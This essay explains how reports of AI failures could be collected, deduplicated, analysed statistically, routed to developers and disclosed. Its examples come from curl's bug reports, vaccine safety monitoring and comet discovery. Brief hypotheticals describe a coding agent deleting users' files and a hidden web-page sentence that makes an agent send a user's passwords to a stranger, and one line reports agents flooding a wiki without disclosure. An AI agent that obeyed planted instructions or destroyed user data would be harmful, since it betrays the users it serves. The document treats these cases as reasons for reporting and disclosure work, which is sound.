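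Stenberg tried several remedies. According to LWN, he added a question to the form about whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans had little effect because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat. He decided against charging a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

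Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports dropped substantially. Ending payment may not have been the only cause, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg suspects that payment was a large part of the problem, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had seen no comparable surge in reports.

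In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but their quality had improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, back to the level before the slop. Nearly all the reports still involved AI. When a Mastodon user asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that curl had changed nothing and "the tooling changed".

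A clearinghouse for AI failures should not reject reports because a model helped to write them. In 2025 such a rule would have saved curl's maintainers a lot of time, but by the spring of 2026 it would have excluded nearly every report of a real vulnerability.

Good reports also became a problem because there were so many. In April, curl was receiving one every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. By May there was more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

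The project then refused vulnerability reports throughout July, except from customers with a support contract. Stenberg thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. At the start of August, he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

Curl's temporary refusal of reports could have delayed the fix for a serious flaw. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. If Tong had found the flaw in early July, curl would not have accepted the report until August.

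Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Only reports of the two highest grades stay private. Staff could quickly tell that over 90% of earlier submissions fell below those grades. Attackers can now read about minor flaws before curl releases a fix, but Stenberg accepts this in order to cope with the volume of reports.

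In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because following its advice would have created the flaw it described. So 11% of the findings were true if only vulnerabilities count, but 91% were true if anything that needed fixing counts. A clearinghouse for AI failures therefore has to define what counts as a true report before it can calculate a meaningful base rate.

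### More true reports than anyone can fix

Anthropic's own records show that software flaws can be found faster than developers fix them. In Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, the company and its partners use AI to search important software for security flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which covers the open-source part of this work, shows that the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May, and that developers had fixed 97 of them.

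VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November. Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since early September. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure".

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 4,866 as the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported to developers. Developers had fixed 217, or about 4%. Dividing 217 by the 37,966 candidates in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives 0.6%, which is misleading because the candidates include every crash or suspicion that Claude produced, before anyone had sorted them, and developers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about.

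The 4% figure may be too low. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own software. Fixes also come some time after reports, but the gap between the number of reports and the number of fixes is still very large.

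False alarms do not seem to be the main cause. The true positive rate in the ledger is 94.2%, although Anthropic warns that this is only a rough guide and that some of those verdicts may be wrong. One bottleneck is human review. By 8 October, people had examined only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). After review, the developers, many of them volunteers, have to write the fixes.

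Delay creates further work. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Part of the increase could also come from the timing of ledger updates, which Anthropic makes only occasionally and in large batches.

A backlog of AI failure reports could grow in the same way. If the 10,000 reports in the earlier example arrive every month and staff can thoroughly check 400, a single screen leaves 585, or 185 too many. After a year, 2,220 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than five months to be checked. By then the provider may have replaced the model. Two screens would leave only 106 reports a month, well within the staff's capacity, so it could be worth losing a few more true reports of minor failures.

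Senders can help by slowing down. In its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, unless attackers are already using the flaws. Its scanning service is meant for projects that can already keep up and want reports that no person has reviewed. Curl had signed up for the service, but Stenberg still entered the 45 findings over several days to avoid overloading his team.

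User reports have an advantage over AI-generated ones because they usually describe failures that someone encountered while trying to do something. Stenberg finds that AI tools tend to discover bugs that no user has run into, often through combinations of settings that nobody would choose. If people begin running AI agents that search chatbots for failures all day, a clearinghouse could put the reports from ordinary use first.

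Long reports are another burden. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He asks for a first paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem in a few sentences. An AI clearinghouse could ask for the same, in whatever language the user prefers, because people who can't say what went wrong may not have understood the report they are sending.

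### Deliberately false reports

People have more to gain from inventing an AI failure than from inventing a comet. A company could benefit from a scandal about a competitor's chatbot, and campaigners might want to force a provider to withdraw a model or change its politics. Even if none of their false reports were accepted, they could delay the checking of real ones. If they sent 10,000 plausible reports and half passed the first screen, staff who can check 400 a month would need more than a year to clear them.

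The simplest defence is to limit how many reports an account can send. A limit of three a day is generous for an honest user, but someone with 1,000 accounts could still send 3,000 a day. Curl's experience with bans suggests that people will open new accounts if they can do so freely. Stenberg's list of features for a reporting system therefore includes a minimum account age as well as limits on the number of reports. Both would delay a genuine newcomer, so a clearinghouse should make an exception for reports of severe failures with good evidence.

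A deposit would make false reports expensive. If each reporter paid $5 and lost it only if the report was careless or dishonest, 10,000 fake reports would cost $50,000. A large competitor could still afford that, and many ordinary users would not bother to enter their card details. If the deposit put off half of the reporters in the earlier example, there would be one report for every 2,000 occurrences instead of one for every 1,000. It makes more sense to ask for deposits only from people who want a reward.

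Verified use is probably the strongest defence. If the provider checks each report against its logs, it can reject invented transcripts and see whether the user coaxed the model into failing. The provider could also tell a clearinghouse whether the account had a history of normal use, without sharing its other conversations. None of this works for open models that people run themselves.

A rival with a grudge may search harder than anyone else and find real failures. Staff should judge the rival's evidence as they would anyone else's, but a thousand near-identical complaints from new accounts should not raise a case's priority. Honest users can send a similar flood of complaints after a popular post, so it is safest to check one or two before deciding whether to reject the rest.

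Dishonest people could also volunteer as judges and vote to confirm every accusation against one company. Staff can test for this by mixing in reports they know are false. An honest judge who wrongly accepts 20% of false reports would accept five out of five only about one time in 3,000, provided the reports are deceptive in different ways. The test reports have to accuse the same company the judge is suspected of targeting, because a careful saboteur would judge reports about other companies honestly.

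Providers have an incentive to call their critics malicious. The curl project publishes every report, including the wrong ones, once it has dealt with it, so anyone can see whether it treated the reporter fairly. Most reports of AI failures can't be published this way because they contain private conversations. A clearinghouse could still publish how many reporters it had banned and why, and let an outside reviewer read the evidence when someone appeals.

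## Finding a pattern in many weak reports

Suppose a health chatbot tells 50% of women with a certain kind of chest pain to rest instead of seeing a doctor, but only 40% of men with the same symptoms. One of the women told to rest complains. A checker can match her transcript to the provider's log and rerun the conversation, and about half of the new answers will again tell her to rest. This confirms what the chatbot told her, but it doesn't show that the chatbot treats women differently, because it gives many men the same advice. Only a comparison of many conversations with women and men can reveal the difference.

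Comet networks are a poor guide here. A comet is one object with one orbit, so a few good positions from several observatories can settle whether it exists. Doubtful sightings of different objects can't be combined to confirm a comet, however many there are. The closest parallel is the way the MAPS team adds up 36 exposures to find a faint object. But all 36 show the same object, whereas complaints about a chatbot come from separate conversations, and somebody has to decide which ones belong together.

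Drug and vaccine regulators face a more similar problem. People fall ill every day for many reasons, so an illness that follows an injection may be a coincidence. Regulators collect the reports and look for illnesses that are reported more often than expected. According to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, the international database VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, and the drug database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held 26.3 million.

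### What vaccine reports can show

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), held another 2.7 million reports. Anyone can report any health problem that follows a vaccination, and doctors and manufacturers must report certain kinds. Nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the problem. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, investigations find that most of the reported problems are not associated with vaccination.

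Together, the reports can produce what regulators call a signal, an unusual pattern or number of reports that deserves a closer look. They can't prove that a vaccine caused an illness. They usually can't show how common the illness is, because the number of people vaccinated is missing. The Covid vaccines were an exception, since the CDC received reliable counts of doses.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how weak the evidence behind a signal can be. Between September 1998 and early July 1999, VAERS received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Before the vaccine existed, about 51 in 100,000 infants in New York were hospitalised for this each year. With some 1.5 million doses given, CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) calculated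 that 14 to 16 infants would develop it within a week of a dose by chance alone. VAERS had 11 such cases, so the raw count gave no cause for alarm.

But VAERS misses many cases. If doctors had reported only half, the true number would have been 22. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. This timing also looked suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because people are probably more likely to report a serious illness that comes soon after a vaccination, as the official VAERS guide points out.

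Investigators therefore turned to hospital records, which don't depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At a large health provider in California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but with so few cases, the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota gave a similar rate. None of this was conclusive, but all three sources suggested that the vaccine raised the risk, and the CDC advised parents and doctors to postpone it until November. Larger studies later put the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield.

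### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues want something similar for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. An organization collects reports about one system from the people that system affects, combines them over time, and acts if the combined reports show a certain result. The organization should decide beforehand which result would lead it to act and what it would do.

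Limiting the reports to one system makes them comparable. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about every kind of AI, so counting their entries reveals little about any one product.

The commitment to act is meant to stop reports from piling up unused. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. For the cooking assistant, the rule could be that staff will test 1,000 recipes within two days if complaints about allergies reach twice their usual share, and will switch off the recipe search if more than five of those recipes contain the wrong ingredient.

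The organization in charge could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity. A provider can fix the system but may prefer to keep quiet about what it finds. An outsider has to rely on publicity or the courts, and may run out of money. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reports, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. No single viewer could have known this. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

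As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### Removing duplicates

Before counting reports, analysts have to find the ones that describe the same event. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same patient's side effect. A chatbot user might likewise report one failure three times, by pressing the report button, emailing a clearinghouse and posting on a forum.

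Exact matching misses duplicates when one report has a typing error or a missing age. It can also match reports of different cases, since two people of the same age and sex may have had the same reaction to the same drug. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes the FDA's method and vigiMatch, which VigiBase uses, as the state of the art. Both estimate the probability that two reports describe the same case, so the reports don't have to agree on every detail. Neither method matches two reports that contain too little information, even if the reports are identical. People can then review the pairs that software can't classify, according to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (2024).

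The same caution about duplicates makes sense for AI failure reports. Two reports that read "it suddenly answered in Korean" may well come from different people, but if both include the same 42-message conversation from 18:52 on 14 November, they almost certainly describe one event. A provider can check for duplicates by comparing conversation IDs, and an outside body could compare hashes of the transcripts.

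Linking duplicate reports is better than deleting them, because the second report may contain details missing from the first. But anyone who uses the data has to know about the links. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports on the same patient, so someone who just counts rows will see an increase in cases that didn't happen.

Copied reports are harder to deal with. Suppose twenty people read a post about a chatbot failure, try the same prompt and report the result. A duplicate check won't catch these reports, because each describes a real failure in a different conversation. They are good evidence that the failure is reproducible, but they don't show how often people encounter it in ordinary use. The form could ask whether the reporter had heard of the failure before it happened to them. Wording is an unreliable way to spot copied reports, because a language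 model can rewrite one complaint in twenty styles or make twenty honest complaints sound alike.

### Grouping similar reports

Deblinder was an early tool for grouping reports of AI failures. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tested it on a program that was more than 99% accurate at detecting whether the person in a photograph was wearing glasses. The researchers showed the program's mistakes to paid online workers, who wrote 163 short explanations of what might have gone wrong. Deblinder picked out key phrases and placed those with similar meanings close together on a map, with "frames" near "rims" and "helmet" near "hat".

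Ten people with experience in machine learning, eight of them doctoral students, then used the map to look for patterns. Seven concluded that the program had trouble with thin, clear or rimless glasses, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four thought the problem was covered eyes. They had all seen the same reports, so some agreement was to be expected.

Even a large group of reports can't establish such a pattern, because the reports cover only failures. Many complaints about clear glasses might just mean that many people wear them. The workers' explanations were also guesses, and perhaps the real problem was that the glasses sat low on the nose. Deblinder therefore let its users try the program on new photographs or edit an old one, for example by darkening the frames, to see whether the answer changed.

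The researchers also retrained the program with 673 extra pictures, many of them of clear glasses and covered faces. It did better than a version given 644 ordinary extra pictures at almost every training set size, though the advantage shrank as the rest of the training set grew. The patterns were evidently useful, but the workers saw only mistakes the researchers had already identified, so the study doesn't show whether users would have noticed them.

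Three of the ten participants were unsure how specific a group should be. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". A broad group can hide a problem among unrelated complaints, while a narrow one may contain too few reports to stand out. If staff try different definitions until one looks alarming, the result is weak evidence of a real problem. They can avoid this by defining the group using last month's reports and counting only new ones.

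A more recent study, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined real feedback from a hospital system on a tool that listens to doctors' appointments and writes the notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the tool for 50,123 appointments. They left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments, and 415 of the doctors left none.

The researchers used software to group the comments by meaning, removed the groups unrelated to safety, and grouped the remaining 390 comments again. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions. The second largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine. It seemed to come mostly from one sleep specialist who wrote many comments, so it doesn't show that the tool was worse at sleep medicine than at other subjects.

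The sleep group still appeared when each doctor was limited to ten comments. The limit affected only five doctors but reduced the total to 101, so the published counts imply that those five had written almost 90% of the safety comments. Anyone who combines reports should count reporters as well as reports, because seventy comments from seventy doctors are much better evidence of a widespread problem than seventy from one.

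Dai and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o summarize the comments. It did reasonably well once the software had grouped them, but its summary of all the unfiltered comments was less orderly. Today's models would probably do better. They could also group complaints written in different languages, which Deblinder's key phrases could not easily do. They may still merge two problems that sound alike, so somebody should read a sample from each group before using its count.

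### Comparing with a baseline

A group of 40 complaints means little until one knows how many to expect. Raw counts mislead because popular products get more complaints. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)* (2025) gives an example from human medicine, where people reported 727 reactions to paracetamol in 2024 and only ten to meloxicam, another painkiller. Presumably far more people take paracetamol.

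Drug regulators get around this by comparing shares of reports. Suppose a chatbot provider has 2,000 reports about its newest version, of which 40 mention invented phone numbers. It has 12,000 reports about other versions, of which 60 mention them. The reporting ratio is

(40 / 2,000) / (60 / 12,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Invented phone numbers make up four times as large a share of the complaints about the new version. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when such a result deserves attention: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a score of at least 4 on the chi-square test, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference. This example scores about 52. Allowing for chance, the ratio probably lies between 2.7 and 6.

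The new version doesn't necessarily invent phone numbers four times as often. The table also includes the number of conversations, which outsiders usually don't know.

| | Newest version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40 million | 60 million |
| All reports | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Reports of invented phone numbers | 40 | 60 |
| Share of reports | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reports of invented numbers per million conversations | 1 | 1 |

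With these numbers, the new version is no more likely to invent a phone number. People have fewer other complaints about it, so this failure makes up a larger share of the total. An AI provider can calculate the last row because it knows how many conversations it has served. An outside clearinghouse doesn't have that count, so providers should at least publish it for each version.

Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies treat such ratios as if they measured risk. They regard the ratio as a first screen, after which someone has to read the individual reports and look for other explanations. In the chatbot example, that person might find that all 40 users had asked about the same restaurant chain.

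### Surges in reporting

Publicity can distort the comparison in either direction. If a popular post about invented phone numbers brought in 60 more reports of them, the ratio would rise from 4 to 9.7 without any change in the chatbot. If instead a post about the new version's tone brought in 6,000 complaints about tone, the ratio would fall to 1, which could hide a real problem with phone numbers. Staff should note the date of any publicity and compare the reports from before and after it. A provider can also search its logs for the failure in conversations from before the post, which the post can't have influenced.

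Changing the reporting system has a similar effect. In October 2026, the US government announced plans to pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries and to update the monitoring system (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, Jake Scott, a doctor, objects that payment will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not more injuries occur. He doesn't object to making reports easier to file.

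More complete reporting is useful, but it makes report counts harder to compare with those from earlier years. An AI provider would have the same problem if it moved its report button to a more prominent place. It could measure the effect by moving the button for half of its users first and comparing how often the two halves report.

### Watching hundreds of categories

A clearinghouse would probably check its counts every week, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a category averages two reports a week and then gets nine. If reports arrive independently, the chance of nine or more in a given week is about 0.00024, or one in 4,200. But staff who check 500 such categories every week make 26,000 checks a year, and luck alone will produce about six alarms.

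Requiring 12 reports instead of nine would cut this to about one false alarm in 28 years, but it would also delay detection. If a real failure raised the average to nine reports a week, the nine-report rule would catch it in just under two weeks on average, and the 12-report rule in about five. The right choice depends on what an alarm leads to. Six false alarms a year are acceptable if an alarm only means that somebody reads nine reports, but not if it makes the provider withdraw a model.

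These figures are far too optimistic if people copy each other. Suppose reports always come in threes, because each person who complains prompts two others to do the same. Nine reports are then only three independent events, compared with the usual two thirds of an event. Each category has about a 3% chance of this in a given week, so the 500 categories would produce around 15 false alarms every week. Setting the cut-off from how much past counts have varied would be safer than using a formula that assumes independence.

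Weekly counts also miss evidence that builds up over several weeks. Four weeks with five reports each would not trigger either rule, yet 20 reports are suspicious when only eight are expected. Adding up all the reports so far could catch this, but repeating an ordinary statistical test on the total whenever a new report arrives will eventually produce a false alarm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use tests designed for repeated looks. They ask whether some group of people sends more than its share of reports. One of their tests works like a series of bets. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users write in Italian, and the provider wants an alarm if they send more than 20% of the reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each report from an Italian user multiplies the money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9.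 If Italian users send exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

so the game is fair, and if they send fewer, the gambler loses on average. The chance that a fair game *ever* turns $1 into $290 is at most one in 290, however long it goes on. If the provider watches 29 groups and raises an alarm only at $290, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%. If Italian users actually send half of the reports, the gambler should reach $290 after about 49 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

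Watching 500 times as many groups only roughly doubles the number of reports needed, from 49 to about 103. The gambler would need $145,000 instead of $290, but the money grows exponentially with the number of reports.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers ran the test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group with more than twice its share of reports. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Both groups turned out to have a raised risk. But the researchers knew in advance which illness to look at. A regulator in early 2021 would have had to watch many illnesses or already suspect this one.

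A group can also be overrepresented in the reports because its members complain more readily. The provider can allow for this by assuming a limit on how much more readily any group complains. For example, if no group reports its problems more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must have at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm (1.75/1.25). The reports themselves cannot confirm that assumption. The opposite error is also possible, since a badly harmed group that rarely complains will never trigger an alarm.

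Dai and colleagues explored this with data on 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. They looked for groups in which lenders refused financially healthy applicants unusually often. No reporting system existed, so they simulated one. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to report, the betting test raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average, and the group it flagged had 1.70 times the average rate of such refusals. The test still found groups with a real grievance when applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report. In that case, the first alarm came after 403 reports on average, and the flagged group had 1.65 times the average rate.

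A faster, approximate test did badly in one setting, where the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average rate. When the researchers asked for stronger evidence by raising the required overrepresentation from 1.2 to 1.8 times, the average wait in the first scenario rose from 638 reports to more than 16,000.

The test also requires knowing each reporter's group and each group's share of all users. Lenders record applicants' race, sex and age, but most chatbot providers don't collect this information. They do know the language, app and model version of each conversation, so these would be the easiest groups to start with. For more personal traits, the provider would have to ask on the report form and survey its users for comparison.

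### Testing the pattern directly

Unlike a vaccine regulator, an AI provider can repeat the event as often as it likes after an alarm. The investigators of RotaShield had to rely on cases that had already happened. In the chest pain example, the provider could send the chatbot 1,000 questions from a man and 1,000 from a woman, identical except for the patient's sex. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the difference should be about 100 answers, more than four times the typical error from chance. The test would take hours and put no patient at risk.

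The provider would still have needed the reports to know which of many possible comparisons to make. As with the peanut recipe, the reports also have to describe the circumstances well enough for the provider to recreate them in a test.

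## Routing reports, timing publication and rewarding reporters

The supermarket whose cooking assistant suggested a peanut sauce may not be able to fix the fault. Its staff can change the recipe search if that was the cause. But if the underlying model caused the fault, the fix is up to the company that trained the model, and every other app built on it may have the same fault. The customer doesn't know which model the app uses, let alone which other companies use it.

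### Who should receive a report

Reporting a comet is easier for an amateur because all measured positions go to the MPC. The MPC can recognise duplicates, and observers need to learn only one set of rules. But when the MPC is slow, everyone has to wait. According to the BAA Comet Section, one comet stayed on the possible-comet page from 27 August to 20 October 2026. A second body that can publish on its own, as CBAT sometimes does, helps guard against such delays.

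For AI, the simplest arrangement is to send each report to the provider, which has the logs and can fix the fault. This also avoids sharing the user's private conversation with anyone else. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw and wants all of these developers to know about it has to report it to each one separately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

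A coordinator could take over that work, as coordinators already do for ordinary software. In coordinated disclosure, as security researchers call it, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker gets time to prepare a fix before the details become public. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that the same procedure should cover AI flaws unrelated to security.

The following year, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. As Stanford CRFM describes it, the Center would receive standardized reports, work out whom each flaw affects and forward the report to them. Recipients could include training data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. In the peanut case, the Center could ask the supermarket which model it uses, then alert the model's developer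 and other companies with cooking apps.

FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, automates part of this. It turns a report into a file that other organizations' software can read. If the report names a model, the program preselects the relevant developers, coordinators and databases, and the reporter decides which of them receive it. FLARE-AI is a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organizations. It also has no staff to settle disputes between a finder and a company over how long to wait before publishing, a job the proposed Center would take on.

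Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of letting the details out before there is a fix, a report to one company leaks 2% of the time, a report to 12 organizations 22% of the time, and a report to 50 organizations 64% of the time. A leak doesn't matter when the report is about a peanut recipe, but when it describes a flaw that criminals could use, the coordinator should tell only the companies that have to fix something, and wait before telling the databases.

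Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems between July 2025 and January 2026, and the table shows who accepted reports at the time. A vulnerability here is a weakness that could lead to harm, usually because an attacker could exploit it.

| Recipient | AI systems covered | What it accepts | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty programme | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No |
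| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities | No |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Its own | Safety incidents | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | No |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported elsewhere | No |
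| AI Incident Database | Any | All of these | Yes |
| AIAAIC and OECD databases | Any | All of these | No |

Organizations that accept reports of every kind of failure mostly keep databases and cannot fix the models. The companies that can fix them mostly ask for reports of vulnerabilities, but a recipe with the wrong ingredient does not sound much like a vulnerability. Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about these channels, so a supermarket customer is even less likely to find them.

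Ideally, therefore, users could report a failure in the app where it happened, and the companies would pass the report on. The supermarket knows whose model it uses, and its contract with the developer could require both sides to forward reports of serious failures. A coordinator would still have to handle flaws that affect several developers and reports that a company ignores.

### When to publish

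CBAT asks people who think they have found a comet to get it confirmed privately and not to post it online. Posting first can send others looking for a comet that isn't there, and the finder may lose the chance to have the comet named after them. Sky & Telescope's *How to Report a Comet Discovery* likewise advises having a friend or a trusted member of the local astronomy club check the find privately.

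The MPC takes a middle course. Anyone can open its NEO Confirmation Page, but the MPC warns that the temporary names and predicted positions there "must not be promulgated". Observers need these data the same night, while a newspaper that printed them a few days later would probably give an outdated path. News of candidates gets out anyway. Norman, for example, wrote about comet MAPS while it was still a candidate.

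Open posting can also speed up confirmation. On 28 August 2026, Hanjie Tan reported a possible comet in images from the spacecraft camera SWAN to a public mailing list. Other members soon found it in images from several other space instruments, and Qicheng Zhang photographed it from the ground on 3 September. The MPC did not list it as a possible comet until 10 September. Tan had little to lose by posting, because a comet found in public spacecraft images is usually named after the instrument, and this one was named comet SWAN.

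Nobody can use news of a comet to hurt anyone, so astronomers risk little more than wasted time and lost credit. For an AI failure, early publication can protect users or help attackers. It is better than waiting if

harm that warned users avoid > extra harm that newly informed attackers cause

Suppose a coding agent deletes the files of 100 users a day, and a public warning would lead 20% of them to switch on a sandbox in time. Each day of delay means 20 more people lose files they could have kept, and a month's delay means 600. Attackers gain nothing from the warning, so it should be published immediately.

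Suppose a sentence hidden in a web page makes the agent send the user's passwords to a stranger, and criminals who know the sentence steal passwords from ten people a day. If publishing it also protected 20% of users but raised the number of attempts to 500 a day, there would be 400 victims a day instead of ten. In this case the finder should tell the companies and wait before publishing.

A third option is often to publish advice without the details. "Don't let the agent browse while it has access to your passwords" protects people without revealing the sentence that triggers the failure. A skilled attacker may still guess the flaw from this, so the advice should be as general as it can be while remaining useful.

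Providers can have good reasons to keep quiet about a failure. They may not yet understand the cause, the evidence may contain someone's private conversation, and a premature warning can be wrong. They may also be embarrassed, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason applies. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had filled a German wiki with posts until outside researchers revealed it. If a publication deadline is set in advance, nobody has to judge the company's motives, because the company can use the time however it likes but can't extend it by staying silent.

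The table gives a possible rule. The numbers of days are suggestions, and each period starts when the provider receives the report.

| | Hard to misuse | Easy to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Publish as soon as someone has confirmed the failure | Publish after a fix, or after 30 days |
| **Severe harm** | Warn users as soon as the evidence is authentic, even if nobody has reproduced the failure | Tell the affected companies at once, give users general advice within days, and publish details after a fix or after 90 days |

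The deleted files belong in the lower left of the table and the password theft in the lower right. A chatbot that can be talked into swearing would belong in the upper right. The coordinator should decide where a failure belongs, because a finder may exaggerate the harm and a provider may exaggerate the danger of publishing. The coordinator could give more time to a provider that shows it is working on a fix. If criminals are already using the flaw, users need the advice immediately.

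Developers of open models can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Delaying publication until a fix is ready therefore protects only people who install the fix, though companies that run the model as a service can use the delay to add a filter.

The curl project's split between public and private reports is a simpler version of this rule. We can't tell from curl how long an AI company needs to fix a failure, since retraining a model may take longer than correcting a line of code.

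The recipient of a report also has to know whether the details are already public, because if they are, there is less reason to wait. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for deciding what to handle first. Of the 12 systems, only CERT's and Google's included a question about it.

### Names for comets

Astronomers reward a comet's discoverer with its name, provided the discovery reaches the right people in the right form. The Minor Planet Center's *IAU Comet-Naming Guidelines*, which an IAU committee adopted in 2003, set out the terms. The main ones are:

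- The observation that counts is the one that lets the MPC ask other people for confirmation.
- Once the MPC has announced the comet, it is usually too late for anyone else to claim it.
- A comet should preferably have no more than two names, and only one from each observing site or programme.
- A formally organized team can use a one-word name or an acronym, as MAPS did.
- A comet that someone finds in publicly posted data generally does not get that person's name.
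- A comet may stay unnamed indefinitely if its orbit is too uncertain, if the find comes too late for others to observe it, or if members of a team disagree about who discovered it.

The rules reward a usable report more than a first sighting. Under the British Astronomical Association's draft guidelines, a finder who doesn't supply the dates, times and positions can't get credit for the discovery. People who don't care about credit can send whatever information they have, but the association follows up such reports only in exceptional cases. An AI clearinghouse could similarly offer a short form for anyone and a longer one for people who want credit.

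The rules can also seem unfair. In 2012 Vitali Nevski and Artyom Novichonok discovered a comet that became famous, but they reported it as an asteroid because they had seen no haze. Others noticed the haze later. Sky & Telescope's *Amateur Comet Hunters Get 2013 Award* explains that the comet was therefore named ISON, after the pair's telescope network, instead of Nevski-Novichonok. The rules give finders who want a comet named after them a reason to claim a haze that may not be there. This is one of the things the MPC's reputation system is meant to prevent.

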